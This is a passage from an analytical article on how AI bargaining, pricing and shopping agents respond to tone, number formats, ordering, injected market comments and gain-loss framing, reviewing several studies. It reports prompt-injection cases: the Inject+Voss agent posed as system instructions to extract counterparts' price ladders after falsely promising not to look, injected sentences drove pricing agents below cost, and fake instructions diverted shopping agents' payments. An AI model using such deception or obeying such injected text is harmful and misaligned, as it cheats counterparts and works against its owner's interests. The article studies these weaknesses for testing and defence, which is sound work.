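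One of the cold agents had instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to the press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026), the agent's counterparts routinely walked away, so it struggled to gain much.

The agents chose their own offers, so this result is not direct evidence that agents refuse offers because of their tone. A warm agent may ask for less, concede sooner or explain its position better, and any of these could bring more deals even if the counterpart ignored the friendly words. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the warm agents used more expressions of gratitude and more tentative phrasing, which can make an offer less firm. The participants also wrote the agents' instructions, so those who asked for warmth may have given better advice on other matters.

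The lower earnings per deal are just as ambiguous. Suppose a cold agent closes five deals that gain it 30 euros each. A warm agent closes the same five on the same terms, plus five difficult ones that the cold agent fails to close, which gain it 10 euros each. The warm agent earns more in total (200 euros versus 150) but less per deal (20 euros versus 30). Leaving out failed negotiations makes it look like the weaker bargainer, although it did at least as well in every negotiation.

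Insults had a similarly mixed effect in NegotiationArena. When Bianchi and colleagues told GPT-4 to be cunning and insult its opponent in the ultimatum game, it came out ahead in 82 percent of the games that had a winner, up from almost none. Its average payoff stayed at around 49 of 100 dollars because more games ended without a deal. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to develop sequences of emotions for a buyer's agent, and these buyers saved more than unemotional ones in all nine pairings of three models. Prices could also vary in that study.

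The competition's other notable tactic, which had little to do with tone, came from an agent called Inject+Voss. It sent messages that looked like system instructions and asked its counterparts to list three offers, from their opening bid to their best and final one. It promised that it would not see the answers, then used them, and came first for value claimed. A seller's agent that answers reveals its minimum price, even if it never accepts less.

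To learn how much of the advantage comes from tone, a tester could replay offers from the finished negotiations in warm and cold versions with the same price, firmness and reasons. She should test agents with good and bad alternatives to a deal, because Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, expects warmth to matter less when one side has no alternative.

### When wording is evidence

Even in such a controlled test, a change in the decision isn't necessarily a fault. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (2006) that a listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers don't choose their words at random. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it was full before. A listener who hears "half empty" and guesses that someone has been drinking from it is reasoning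 well, even though "half full" would have described the same amount of water.

The same reasoning applies to an offer. "95 euros, take it or leave it" suggests that the buyer won't go higher, so a seller without a strict floor may be right to accept it after refusing a plain "95 euros". Rudeness may also be a sign that the buyer will cause trouble later.

Suppose one buyer in ten fails to turn up, and 60 percent of these unreliable buyers are rude, compared with 20 percent of the reliable ones. Out of 100 buyers, 6 are then rude and unreliable, and 18 are rude and reliable. Rude buyers therefore fail to turn up 25 percent of the time, and civil buyers about 5 percent of the time.

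The bicycle is worth 80 euros to the owner, so a completed sale at 104 gains her 24. Say that a buyer who doesn't turn up costs her 10 euros in wasted time. Her expected gain from an offer of 104 is

civil buyer: 0.95 × 24 − 0.05 × 10 ≈ 22 euros

rude buyer: 0.75 × 24 − 0.25 × 10 = 15.5 euros

If someone else has offered her a guaranteed 100 euros, which would gain her 20, her agent should accept the civil offer of 104 and refuse the rude one. A tester who compared only the decisions would record an invariance violation, even though the agent had done what was best for its owner.

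Missing reasons can also be informative. In Binkyte's example, an agent that coordinates disaster relief asks for 70 percent of the supplies for its zone without giving a reason, and another agent refuses. The first agent then reports a 4 percent rise in critical cases overnight, appeals to the rules of triage, and gets the supplies. Binkyte describes the outcome as objectively the same in both cases. The share is the same, but the requests are not equivalent reframings, because the second contains a fact about who needs the supplies that a good coordinator would take into account.

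This argument requires tone to predict something, which it may not do when software writes the messages. A person who is rude in an email may also be rude or careless at the handover, but an agent is rude because its instructions made it so or because a program found that rudeness gets better results. In EvoEmo, the software draws the buyer's next emotion from a table of probabilities and adds a line such as "You feel [angry]" to the prompt. The seller can't infer from this anger what the buyer's budget is or whether he will turn up.

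A software agent can also write politely as easily as rudely. If sellers start to favour civil buyers, every buyer, reliable or not, can have an agent write civil offers. In the example, all buyers would then fail to turn up 10 percent of the time, whatever their tone, and an offer of 104 would be worth 20.6 euros to the owner. Her agent should accept it from anyone. An agent that still refused rude messages would lose money, because tone would no longer predict whether a buyer turns up.

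### What the agent promised

The argument about evidence is weaker once an agent has announced a price threshold. If the owner's agent tells buyers that anyone who pays 100 euros gets the bicycle, it has said that their manners don't matter. A buyer who travels across town with 100 euros on that understanding has a fair complaint if the agent turns him away for being curt, even if curt buyers are less reliable on average. The owner could have allowed for that risk when she set the price.

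So whether a changed decision is a fault depends on what the agent promised. The table applies three possible promises to two agents, one that turns away a rude buyer and another that gives in to a buyer who begs.

| What the agent announced | It accepts 104 from a civil buyer and refuses 104 from a rude one | It refuses a plain 95 and accepts 95 when the buyer begs |
|---|---|---|
| "I refuse anything under 100." | Promise kept | Promise broken |
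| "I accept 100 or more and refuse anything less." | Promise broken | Promise broken |
| "I weigh the price against the risk that the buyer won't turn up." | Promise kept if rude buyers are in fact less reliable | Promise broken, unless begging is a sign of reliability |

The first promise only sets a floor, so the agent doesn't break it by refusing 104. Its owner may still want to know that it loses sales to rude buyers.

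On this view, Binkyte's responder is like the third agent, since its instructions made tone and reasons part of the decision. No promise covered GPT-4's behaviour in the three-turn game. That behaviour would break a promise to accept any positive amount, but might be compatible with a promise to answer unfair treatment in kind. An employer who says that names play no part in its hiring decisions has made the relevant promise, and the missing reruns would show whether the hiring models' decisions are consistent with it.

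A promise is easier to test if it lists everything that may change the answer. Let L(x) stand for the listed features of an offer x, such as its price and payment date. The invariance relation then becomes

L(x) = L(y) ⟹ the policy accepts x and y equally often

If an agent promises to consider only the price, a tester can change the tone, sender and history and expect the same answer. Each factor added to the promise weakens it, because the tester has to hold that factor fixed too. An agent that promises to consider "all relevant circumstances" has promised almost nothing, since it can call any difference between two messages relevant.

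For the bicycle, the owner might write: "The agent accepts any offer of at least 100 euros in cash at collection and refuses any lower one. If an inspection finds a fault, the agent may lower this limit by up to the repair cost. It refuses buyers who have failed to collect before. It ignores tone, names, reasons for wanting a lower price, and offers made in earlier rounds."

The second sentence sets how far the evidence may move the price and in which direction. Without it, an agent that dropped its price to 40 euros over a loose bell could claim to have kept its promise. The tester can also check that a 15-euro repair bill lowers the limit by the same amount whether the buyer mentions it kindly or rudely, and that a 30-euro bill always lowers it by at least as much as a 15-euro bill.

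Publishing the list shows buyers which claims are worth making, so the owner should include only facts that the agent can check, such as an inspection report or its own record of past sales. A story about a sick child may be true and deserve sympathy, but if the list allows it and the agent can't verify it, many buyers will make one up. Publishing the list also prevents the owner from turning away a rude buyer who offers 100 euros. She can keep that freedom by announcing only a floor, but buyers will then have less reason to believe that an offer of 100 will be enough.

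## Number formats, ordering and comments in two simulated markets

An owner listing what her agent must ignore is more likely to think of tone and names than of the dollar sign in front of a price or which seller replies first. Researchers have tested details like these in two simulated markets, one where language models compete in setting prices and one where they shop for meals and hire contractors.

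### A market with two sellers

Lee and Park (2026), in *Market Signal Injection*, studied agents that each set the price of one firm's product. Two or three firms sell similar products that cost them $1.00 apiece, and each agent chooses a price in every one of 300 rounds. Its instructions are to maximise long-run profit. Before each choice it reads all the prices of the last five rounds and its own profits. It also knows the formula that determines sales. With two firms, the share of potential customers who buy from firm 1 is

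q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (1 + e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices in dollars, and the 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm.

If each firm charges the best price it can, given the other's price, both end up at about $1.47. Each sells to 47 percent of the potential customers and earns about 22 cents per potential customer. If the firms instead maximised their joint profit, they would both charge about $1.92 and earn 34 cents each. Lee and Park place the actual results on a scale between these two benchmarks:

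index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

The average covers all firms and the last 50 rounds. An index of 0 matches the competitive benchmark, and 1 matches the joint maximum. One unit of the index is worth about 11.5 cents, so firms that earn nothing score −1.95, and a score below that means they sold at a loss on average.

In the experiment's scenario, a rival can influence how market data reaches one of the agents, perhaps through a company that formats the data. The rival can't change the agent's instructions or tell it what to charge. Lee and Park do not claim that anyone does this in real markets.

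Earlier work had changed the instructions instead. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 21 runs for each of two opening passages, which found that seemingly innocuous wording could change prices considerably. One passage stressed protecting profitability, while the other mentioned aggressive pricing and the extra sales that can come from undercutting a competitor. An agent could reasonably read these as different instructions. Lee and Park edited only the data, so their experiment is a better test of equivalent reframing.

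### Which edits keep the information the same

The researchers used seven number formats, five orders of entries and six added sentences. Only some of these changes leave the agent with exactly the same information.

| Edit | Example | Same information? |
|---|---|---|
| Currency sign, cents or words | "147 cents" instead of "1.47" | Yes |
| One decimal place | "1.5" instead of "1.47" | No, because 1.46 and 1.47 now look the same |
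| Added market average | "1.47 (market avg: 1.50)" | Nearly, since the agent could calculate the average from the prices |
| Order of entries | The rival's price before the agent's own | Yes, because each price keeps its label |
| Sentence about demand | "Market conditions are stagnating with weakening demand." | Only if the agent trusts the sales formula more than the sentence |
| Sentence about rivals | A price war seems to be developing | No, because the formula doesn't predict what rivals will charge |

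Lee and Park acknowledge these differences in their appendices. They add that a version with four decimal places can reveal digits that the standard display cuts off.

The sentence about demand is the most debatable case. Sales in the simulation follow the same formula in every round, so the claim that demand is weakening is false, and an agent that relies on the formula should ignore it. But the sentence appears under the label "Market signal:", next to the real market data, so a human manager might well decide that the formula was out of date. Outside the simulation, where nobody knows the demand formula, such a comment could be the most useful line in the message.

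### One sentence about weak demand

Lee and Park tested nine open-weight models and three commercial ones. The table shows the effect of the "stagnating" sentence in markets with two firms. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| Model | Index without the sentence | Index with the sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −3.84 | 3.69 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −3.95 | 2.76 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −3.78 | 2.70 |
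| GPT-4o-mini | +0.59 | −1.95 | 2.54 |
| GPT-4o | +0.61 | −1.88 | 2.49 |
| Llama-70B | +0.05 | −1.83 | 1.88 |
| Qwen-14B | −0.53 | −1.92 | 1.39 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.72 | −0.41 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −2.47 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-32B | −1.45 | −1.90 | 0.45 |
| Qwen-72B | −1.60 | −1.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-27B | −1.85 | −1.89 | 0.04 |

GPT-4o's firms went from a profit of 29 cents per potential customer to less than 1 cent, and Gemma-9B's firms went from a profit of 21 cents to a loss of 22 cents.

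Lee and Park conclude that larger models are not consistently more robust, and the last column supports this. Within the Qwen family, the change rose from 0.72 to 1.39 between the 7B and 14B models, then fell to 0.35 for the largest. But the size of the change depends partly on where each model started. Gemma-27B's firms earned almost nothing even without the sentence, so its change of 0.04 doesn't show that it is robust.

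The scores with the sentence do vary with model size. The four smallest models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all scored well below −1.95, so their firms sold at a loss. None of the larger open-weight models did, although most made hardly any profit.

Believing the sentence would not justify such results. Suppose an agent took it to mean that customers now valued both products 50 cents less. By the sales formula, the competitive price would fall from $1.47 to $1.40. If both firms made that cut while demand was really unchanged, the index would be about −0.28. Claude Haiku 4.5's −0.41 is not far from this, but the other models' scores are much lower. Selling below cost makes no sense at all, because the price that earns a firm the most in a round is

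best price = 1 + 0.25 / (1 − q)

where q is the firm's own share of customers. Since q lies between 0 and 1, this is never less than $1.25, whatever the rival charges.

The second firm's agent ran on the same model but never saw the sentence. In the two-firm markets, its price still moved 83 to 99 percent as much as the first firm's. Near the competitive price, the best reply to a small cut would be a cut only about 42 percent as large. Part of the drop in the index therefore comes from the second agent cutting its price too much in response to the first, so the index overstates the first agent's reaction to the sentence.

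Another weakness of the index is that a low score can mean a firm lost its profit by charging either too much or too little. The simulation caps prices at $3.50. If both firms charge that, hardly anyone buys, and the index is −1.892. Gemma-9B scored −1.892 after a sentence about rising costs and −1.891 after one about a shift to premium pricing, with almost no variation between runs. It almost certainly raised its price to the cap in both cases, whereas after the "stagnating" sentence it sold below cost. Someone who looked only at the index could mistake all three for the same kind of failure. A bargaining test avoids this problem if it records the price the agent accepts instead of the profit.

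### Neutral sentences and an agent that cannot read

Any extra line of text might disturb an agent, regardless of its content. To check this, Lee and Park replaced the "stagnating" sentence with neutral ones, such as a remark that firms set prices over a series of rounds. They tested three neutral sentences on each of three small models.

The neutral sentences had no statistically significant effect in any of the nine comparisons with the baseline, but the "stagnating" sentence had a significant effect in all three models. In these runs, the "stagnating" sentence moved Gemma-9B from +0.33 to −4.01, while the neutral sentences left it between +0.22 and +0.41.

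The evidence for Llama-8B is less clear. Its index was +0.79 without any sentence and +0.53, −0.09 and −0.27 with the neutral ones. Each condition had only five runs, and these varied a lot, so no single drop is significant, but the three together are. A neutral sentence may therefore have reduced the profits of Llama-8B's firms. The "stagnating" sentence lowered the index by 3.88, about five times the average drop with the neutral sentences, so the meaning of the sentence clearly mattered too.

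A reassuring comment that demand was steady had no consistent effect. Qwen-7B's firms earned significantly more with it, while average earnings for Llama-8B and Gemma-9B fell by amounts that could be due to chance. The comment agreed with the formula the agents already had, so a change in either direction is hard to justify as a response to new information.

For comparison, Lee and Park also ran a program that calculates its best price from the formula and ignores any text. Its index was exactly 0 with every sentence, which they acknowledge was inevitable, so this result doesn't explain why language models react. The program does provide a correct answer for the simulated market, much as known payoffs did for the negotiating agents in TERMS-Bench. Comparison with that answer shows that the models' prices were wrong and not just inconsistent.

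### Formats and order compared with noise

Writing amounts with currency signs, in cents or in words is the closest these experiments come to offering 9,500 cents instead of 95 euros. These changes had smaller effects than the "stagnating" sentence, so the noise baseline matters more. Lee and Park's design happens to include one, because with two firms, the version that lists the agent's own price first is identical to the standard text. Any difference between the results of the two versions must therefore come from something other than wording.

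| Model | Standard text | Same text, other runs | Dollar sign | Cents | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | −1.75 | −1.45 | −1.14 | −1.55 | −0.42 |
| Llama-8B | −1.19 | −0.32 | +0.76 | −0.85 | +0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | −1.08 | −0.82 | −1.43 | −1.35 | −1.23 |
| Gemma-9B | −0.15 | −0.03 | +0.13 | +0.77 | +0.26 |

Lee and Park count an edit as a successful attack if it moves the index by more than 0.5, but Llama-8B's index moved by 0.87 with no edit. For Qwen-7B, the difference between the two sets of identical texts was smaller but statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Testing 18 edits on four small models makes 72 comparisons in the two-firm markets alone. Lee and Park did not correct for multiple comparisons, so three or four should look significant by chance.

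The problem is bigger for Llama-8B, whose index for the standard text was −1.19 in the main runs but +0.79 in the later control runs. Results within each set were close together, so randomness is an unlikely cause of the gap, which Lee and Park don't explain. A dollar sign raises Llama-8B's index by almost 2 compared with the first figure but changes it by practically nothing compared with the second.

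Writing prices in words gives the best evidence that a strictly equivalent format matters. It raised Qwen-7B's index by 1.33 and Qwen-32B's by 1.43, from −1.45 to −0.02, and both increases are well beyond the gap between the identical texts for Qwen-7B. The same edit lowered the index by 0.65 for Qwen-14B and 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini, but both decreases could be chance. It made little difference for GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5.

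Reordering the entries also moved profits in both directions. When the cheapest firm came first in each round's record, Mistral-7B's index fell from −1.08 to −2.60, while Gemma-27B's rose from −1.85 to +0.98. Gemma-27B's rise is the largest effect of any strictly equivalent edit. However, in each condition, all five runs gave the same index to three decimal places, which is odd for a model whose output is partly random. Perhaps the firms settled on the same prices every time, or the five runs may have used the same random numbers, in which case they amount to a single run. Lee and Park note that their software did not pass the recorded random seeds to the program that generated the text.

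The way software summarises past rounds for an agent may also matter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that prices depend on more than the model and its prompt, and that summarised histories change how agents search for a good price. A summary leaves out information, so it isn't an equivalent reframing of the full history. Still, a company that upgrades the software around its agent could change the agent's prices without changing its instructions.

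### Removing the sentence or limiting the price

One of the two defences Lee and Park tested is a program that cleans the data before the agent reads it. It deletes any line marked "Market signal:", strips dollar signs and notes about averages, and converts cents to dollars. This only partly puts the data into a canonical form, since the program doesn't convert prices written in words or restore the order of entries.

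With the sentence deleted, GPT-4o's index recovered from −1.88 to +0.08, against +0.61 in the baseline. Lee and Park describe the remaining gap of 0.53 as a residual impact, but chance is a more likely reason. The gap is not statistically significant, and after the deletion the agent reads nearly the same text as in the baseline. The only difference left should be the dollar signs on its own profits, which the program also strips. The gap exceeds 0.5 for four of the twelve models, and for two of those the cleaned version did better than the baseline. This is another sign that a change of 0.5 is too small to count as a successful attack.

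Deleting every comment also removes true and useful ones. If a supplier's factory has burned down and the comment reporting it is deleted, the agent will misprice the supplier's goods. The program works perfectly in this simulation only because none of the comments contain useful information.

The other defence leaves the sentence in place and restricts the price. Under its instructions, the agent must charge at least its cost, stay between $1.00 and $2.50, and change its price by no more than 15 percent per round. A program then corrects any price that breaks these limits. GPT-4o's index with the "stagnating" sentence improved only from −1.88 to −1.60. Gemma-9B's rose from −3.84 to −1.89, so its firms stopped making losses but still earned almost nothing. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with the limits, falling from −0.41 to −1.09.

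The limits were probably too loose to help much. An agent that charges exactly $1.00 earns nothing but still obeys all of them. A lower limit of $1.25 would have cost a profit-maximising firm nothing, since it would never want to charge less. If both firms had charged $1.25, the index would have been about −0.88.

The limits also changed prices when nobody had tampered with the data, raising Qwen-7B's index from −1.52 to +0.84 in a separate set of runs. Adding the "stagnating" sentence then lowered the index to −1.82, a change of 2.67. Without the limits, the sentence changed it by 0.84. So the limits made the agent more sensitive to the sentence, even though it ended up with more profit than it did without them. Whether the limits count as a success depends on whether the owner cares more about the worst result or about how much a rival can influence her agent.

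Lee and Park also checked whether the edits could be detected from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of four small models, and the best classifiers separated edited from unedited data without error. But they were just as accurate when the edit only wrote prices in words, which moved Mistral-7B's index by only 0.16, so an alarm based on such a classifier would also go off for harmless formatting.

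### From setting prices to accepting offers

These agents never accepted or refused an offer or announced a threshold, so the results can't be converted into a threshold shift. We can't infer from a change of 2.49 in the index how much less a seller would take for a bicycle. The closest thing to a floor is the product's cost. The four small models went below it after one sentence with no number in it, but their instructions didn't forbid that.

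Repetition also makes the effects larger than they would be in a single sale. If the sentence lowers an agent's price by 3 cents in the first round, the lower price appears in the history that both agents read in the second round, and the next cut starts from there. To find the effect on a single decision, a tester could present the same five-round history 100 times in each format and compare the prices the agent sets.

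Bargaining agents should have the same basic weakness, because they also read prices as text and have to interpret them. Tampering would be easier, because a buyer writes his own messages and can choose any format or add any remark about the market, while a rival of a pricing agent needs access to its data feed. Limiting the output would leave a similar gap in both settings. A program that blocks every sale under 100 euros would stop the bicycle from going for 93, but it wouldn't help if a gloomy remark about the second-hand market persuaded the agent to take 100 from a buyer who would have paid 112.

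### The first proposal to arrive

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market in which customers' agents deal with businesses' agents. A customer might want a plate of flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent searches the market, exchanges messages with restaurants, receives priced proposals, and pays for one. Its task is to meet all her requirements at the lowest price.

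The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, first tested whether the order of search results affected which of three identical businesses a model chose. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. Qwen3-4B, a small model, chose the last business 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

The order in which proposals arrived had a much stronger effect and affected every model. Agents chose the first proposal in 60 to 100 percent of cases, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reaching 100 percent in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors. It chose the first proposal in 60 percent of cases and the third in 13.3 percent. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gives a business an advantage of 10 to 30 times, which could lead businesses to invest in fast replies instead of better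 or cheaper service.

The figures for GPT-4.1 are consistent with 9 and 2 choices out of 15, so the samples may have been small. If so, there could be a moderate bias in search order despite the even results. A rate of 100 percent is convincing even with 15 cases, because an agent that picked at random among three proposals would almost never choose the first all 15 times.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no preference among the three positions in a list, but in some conditions it always accepted the first proposal it received. The preference therefore probably depends more on when an offer arrives than on where it appears in the text. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents accept the first offer that seems good enough without really comparing it with others.

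This could also explain why the agents did worse when they had more choice. When the search returned 100 results instead of 3, the total gain to restaurant customers fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. A careful buyer should do no worse with a longer list, apart from the effort of reading it, because the good options are still there. But an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get an unsuitable proposal first. Bansal and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it separately.

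### How much the order is worth

If the proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing when the agent takes the first one, and that rule breaks ties as well as any other. The preference harms the customer only if the agent still takes the first proposal when a later one is better. How often an agent picks the first of several equal proposals doesn't show whether it would do that.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured in money how much a selling point influences shopping agents. They gave an agent two matched products, added a selling point to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The extra price is what the selling point is worth to the agent, much like the threshold shift for the bicycle. In six of their conditions, agents chose the product with the selling point at least 95 percent of the time when prices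 were equal, but the price increase needed to bring this down to half ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent.

Similarly, two agents that both take the first proposal every time might react very differently if the second were 2 percent cheaper. To find out, a tester could lower the second proposal's price step by step until each agent chooses it half the time.

Buecheler and colleagues also point out that averaging can hide a preference for the first option. If an agent always picks the first option, and each of two products comes first in half of the trials, the agent chooses each product 50 percent of the time and seems indifferent between them. The tester should report the results for each order separately as well as the average.

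Telling an agent to ignore order may not help. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), the researchers told shopping agents not to let a product's position on the page influence them. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, this made no statistically significant difference to the effect of position. Telling the agents to put price first made them more sensitive to price, but position still mattered. Shuffling the options before the agent sees them is more reliable because no seller can count on getting the best position, although the agent remains as biased as before.

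### False claims

Bansal and colleagues also tested six versions of a business's description. An honest one served as the control. Two used familiar sales tactics, one claiming invented awards and the other invented popularity. Another spread fear about competing businesses. The last two contained text that posed as instructions to the customer's agent, one mild and one strong.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was hardly affected by any of them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though the strong fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and fake instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

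The dishonest descriptions test whether an agent believes false claims, not whether its choice depends on presentation. How well an agent resists such claims does not reliably predict how it handles order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted best, but in some conditions it still took the first proposal every time. An owner who has tested her agent only against lies and fake instructions may therefore miss a weakness that an honest business can exploit by replying quickly.

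### When waiting has a cost

If an agent sees all three proposals before deciding, the order in which they arrive shouldn't change its choice, because it has the same information either way. If it has to decide after the first proposal, order can reasonably matter, because it must weigh that proposal against others it hasn't seen.

Suppose the bicycle owner's agent receives an offer of 104 euros on Monday. By Tuesday another buyer will offer either 100 or 112, with equal chances. If Monday's offer stays open, the agent can take the better of the two, which brings

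0.5 × 104 + 0.5 × 112 = 108 euros on average

If Monday's offer expires, the agent has to take whatever comes:

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 112 = 106 euros on average

Suppose keeping the bicycle for another day costs the owner 3 euros. If Monday's offer of 104 euros stays open, waiting is worth 105 euros, so the agent should wait. If the offer expires, waiting is worth only 103 euros, so the agent should accept it.

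When offers expire, the final price can depend on the order in which they arrive, even though the agent makes no mistake. The agent sells for 112 if that offer comes on Monday and 104 comes on Tuesday, but for 104 if the order is reversed. A tester who compared only the final prices would record this difference as a violation.

In Magentic Marketplace, by contrast, the customer's gain is the value of a suitable meal or service minus its price, and waiting does not reduce it. The agents had contacted several businesses and could expect more replies. By this measure, an agent that paid at once gave up the chance of a cheaper or more suitable proposal for no benefit. The agents may have picked up the habit from human commerce, where delay usually has a downside, but their task was to find the lowest price.

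A tester can separate the two explanations by running the market in two ways. In one, the software holds all proposals until a deadline and delivers them together in random order, so any effect of order is a fault. In the other, proposals arrive one at a time, and the instructions state what each minute of waiting costs and whether earlier proposals stay open. A sensible agent should take the first proposal more often as the cost of waiting rises. An agent that takes it just as often when waiting is free is ignoring the cost.

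## Offers and requests worded as gains or losses

A seller's agent that can take a sure price today or wait for a better one is choosing between a certainty and a gamble. People often choose differently when the same outcomes are described as losses instead of gains, which psychologists call gain-loss framing. Unlike a buyer's rudeness or a gloomy remark about the market, a change of framing can leave every fact in a message unchanged, so it is well suited to metamorphic testing. Some published experiments, however, change the facts along with the framing.

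### From the disease problem to a price offer

The best-known example is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in which people choose between two programmes to protect 600 people. One is certain to save 200. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one, so it also saves 200 on average. Most people chose the certain programme when they read that 200 would be saved, but few chose it when they read that 400 would die.

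Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, offers an explanation. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further unit matters a little less to them than the one before. Suppose that saving x people feels as good as √x, and losing x people feels as bad as √x. Then the two programmes compare as follows:

lives saved: certainty √200 ≈ 14.1, gamble ⅓ × √600 ≈ 8.2

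deaths: certainty −√400 = −20, gamble −⅔ × √600 ≈ −16.3

The certainty is better in the first line and the gamble in the second. Only the reference point has changed, from everyone dying to nobody dying. (In the full theory losses also weigh more than equal gains, but that would multiply both figures in the second line and leave the choice the same.)

A price offer can work the same way. Suppose the bicycle's owner is asking 120 euros. She moves abroad on Sunday and will have to leave the bicycle behind if it hasn't sold. The repair shop offers 100 euros and wants an answer now. A student will pay 120 euros if his grant arrives by Saturday. The probability of that is five in six, so waiting for him is also worth 100 euros on average.

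| What the wording describes | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Both choices | "Accept and you get 100 of the 120 euros. Wait and you have a 5-in-6 chance of getting all 120 and a 1-in-6 chance of getting nothing." | "Accept and you lose 20 of the 120 euros. Wait and you have a 5-in-6 chance of losing nothing and a 1-in-6 chance of losing all 120." |
| A probability | "The chance that the student can pay is 5 in 6." | "The chance that the student can't pay is 1 in 6." |
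| The result of one choice | "If you accept, you will have our 100 euros." | "If you refuse, you will not have our 100 euros." |

The payoffs are the same in both columns. In the last row the two sentences describe different choices, but both follow from the shop's offer, so an agent that has read the offer learns nothing new from either. "If you refuse, you'll be stuck with the bicycle" would fail the check, because it makes a claim about the student.

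A floor of 100 euros allows the agent either to accept or to wait.

### Six models and seven information cards

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested choices like the disease problem in four scenarios: an outbreak, a reserve fund, storm damage and a wildfire. Each scenario put 600 units at risk, such as people, hectares or thousands of dollars, and offered a safe option that kept a third of them. Each had a gain version and a loss version. In some runs, the model could first ask to read some of seven cards about the options, on topics such as cost, timing and side effects. The limit was two, three or four cards.

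The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the gap between the two wordings at each card limit. Each percentage comes from about 120 runs, and the gaps come from unrounded figures.

| Model | Safe choices without cards, gain / loss | Gap, no cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
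| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, the wording had a large effect on every model. To count a gap as acceptably small, Chandramouli and Gernand required its whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie between −10 and +10 points. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this requirement. Ten showed a gap of at least 10 points that chance was unlikely to explain, and six were inconclusive. GPT-4o's 6-point gap with four cards was inconclusive because its interval extended above 10.

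Most of the cards counted against the gamble, as Chandramouli and Gernand point out. The models already chose the safe option almost every time in the gain version, so the rate of safe choices had much room to rise only in the loss version. The results therefore don't necessarily show that extra information makes models less sensitive to wording.

Suppose a model chooses the safe option 99 percent of the time in the gain version and 38 percent in the loss version, and the cards multiply its odds of a safe choice by 40 in both. The rates rise to 99.97 and 96 percent. The gap shrinks from 61 points to 4, much as GPT-4.1's did, but the wording still changes the odds by the same factor.

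A tester could separate the two explanations by adding cards that favour the gamble. She could also vary the number of people the safe option saves until the model chooses that option half the time under each wording. In the bicycle example, she would vary the shop's sure price and report the difference between the wordings as a threshold shift.

### Reasoning models and mirrored payoffs

All six models in the card study answered directly, with Gemini's reasoning step turned off. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found that they fell into two groups. The reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly chose the option with the higher average payoff and were hardly affected by gain-loss framing or the order of the options. The conversational models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and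 Claude Haiku 4.5, were sensitive to both, and framing affected them more than it affected the study's 360 human participants. Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference.

For a negotiator, the way Ge and colleagues measured framing matters. They calculated

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

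where p is the share of runs in which a model chose a particular option. An agent that makes the same choice under both wordings would normally have p(gain) = p(loss). This formula instead rewards it for making opposite choices, which suggests that the loss version mirrored the payoffs rather than redescribing them.

Suppose an agent can take 60 dollars or a 70 percent chance of 100. The gamble is worth 70 on average, so an agent that maximises its average payoff takes it. In the mirrored version, the agent must accept either a certain loss of 60 dollars or a 70 percent chance of losing 100. The gamble now loses 70 on average, so the agent is right to switch to the certain loss. If p is the share of choices in which an agent gambles, this agent has p(gain) = 1 and p(loss) = 0, and a perfect score of 1. An agent that avoids every gamble has p = 0 in both versions and scores 0, even though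 the wording has not changed its choices and its owner may simply dislike risk.

The result is therefore good evidence that reasoning models calculate reliably with both gains and losses, but weaker evidence that they would respond the same way to two descriptions of the same offer.

### One probability in two forms

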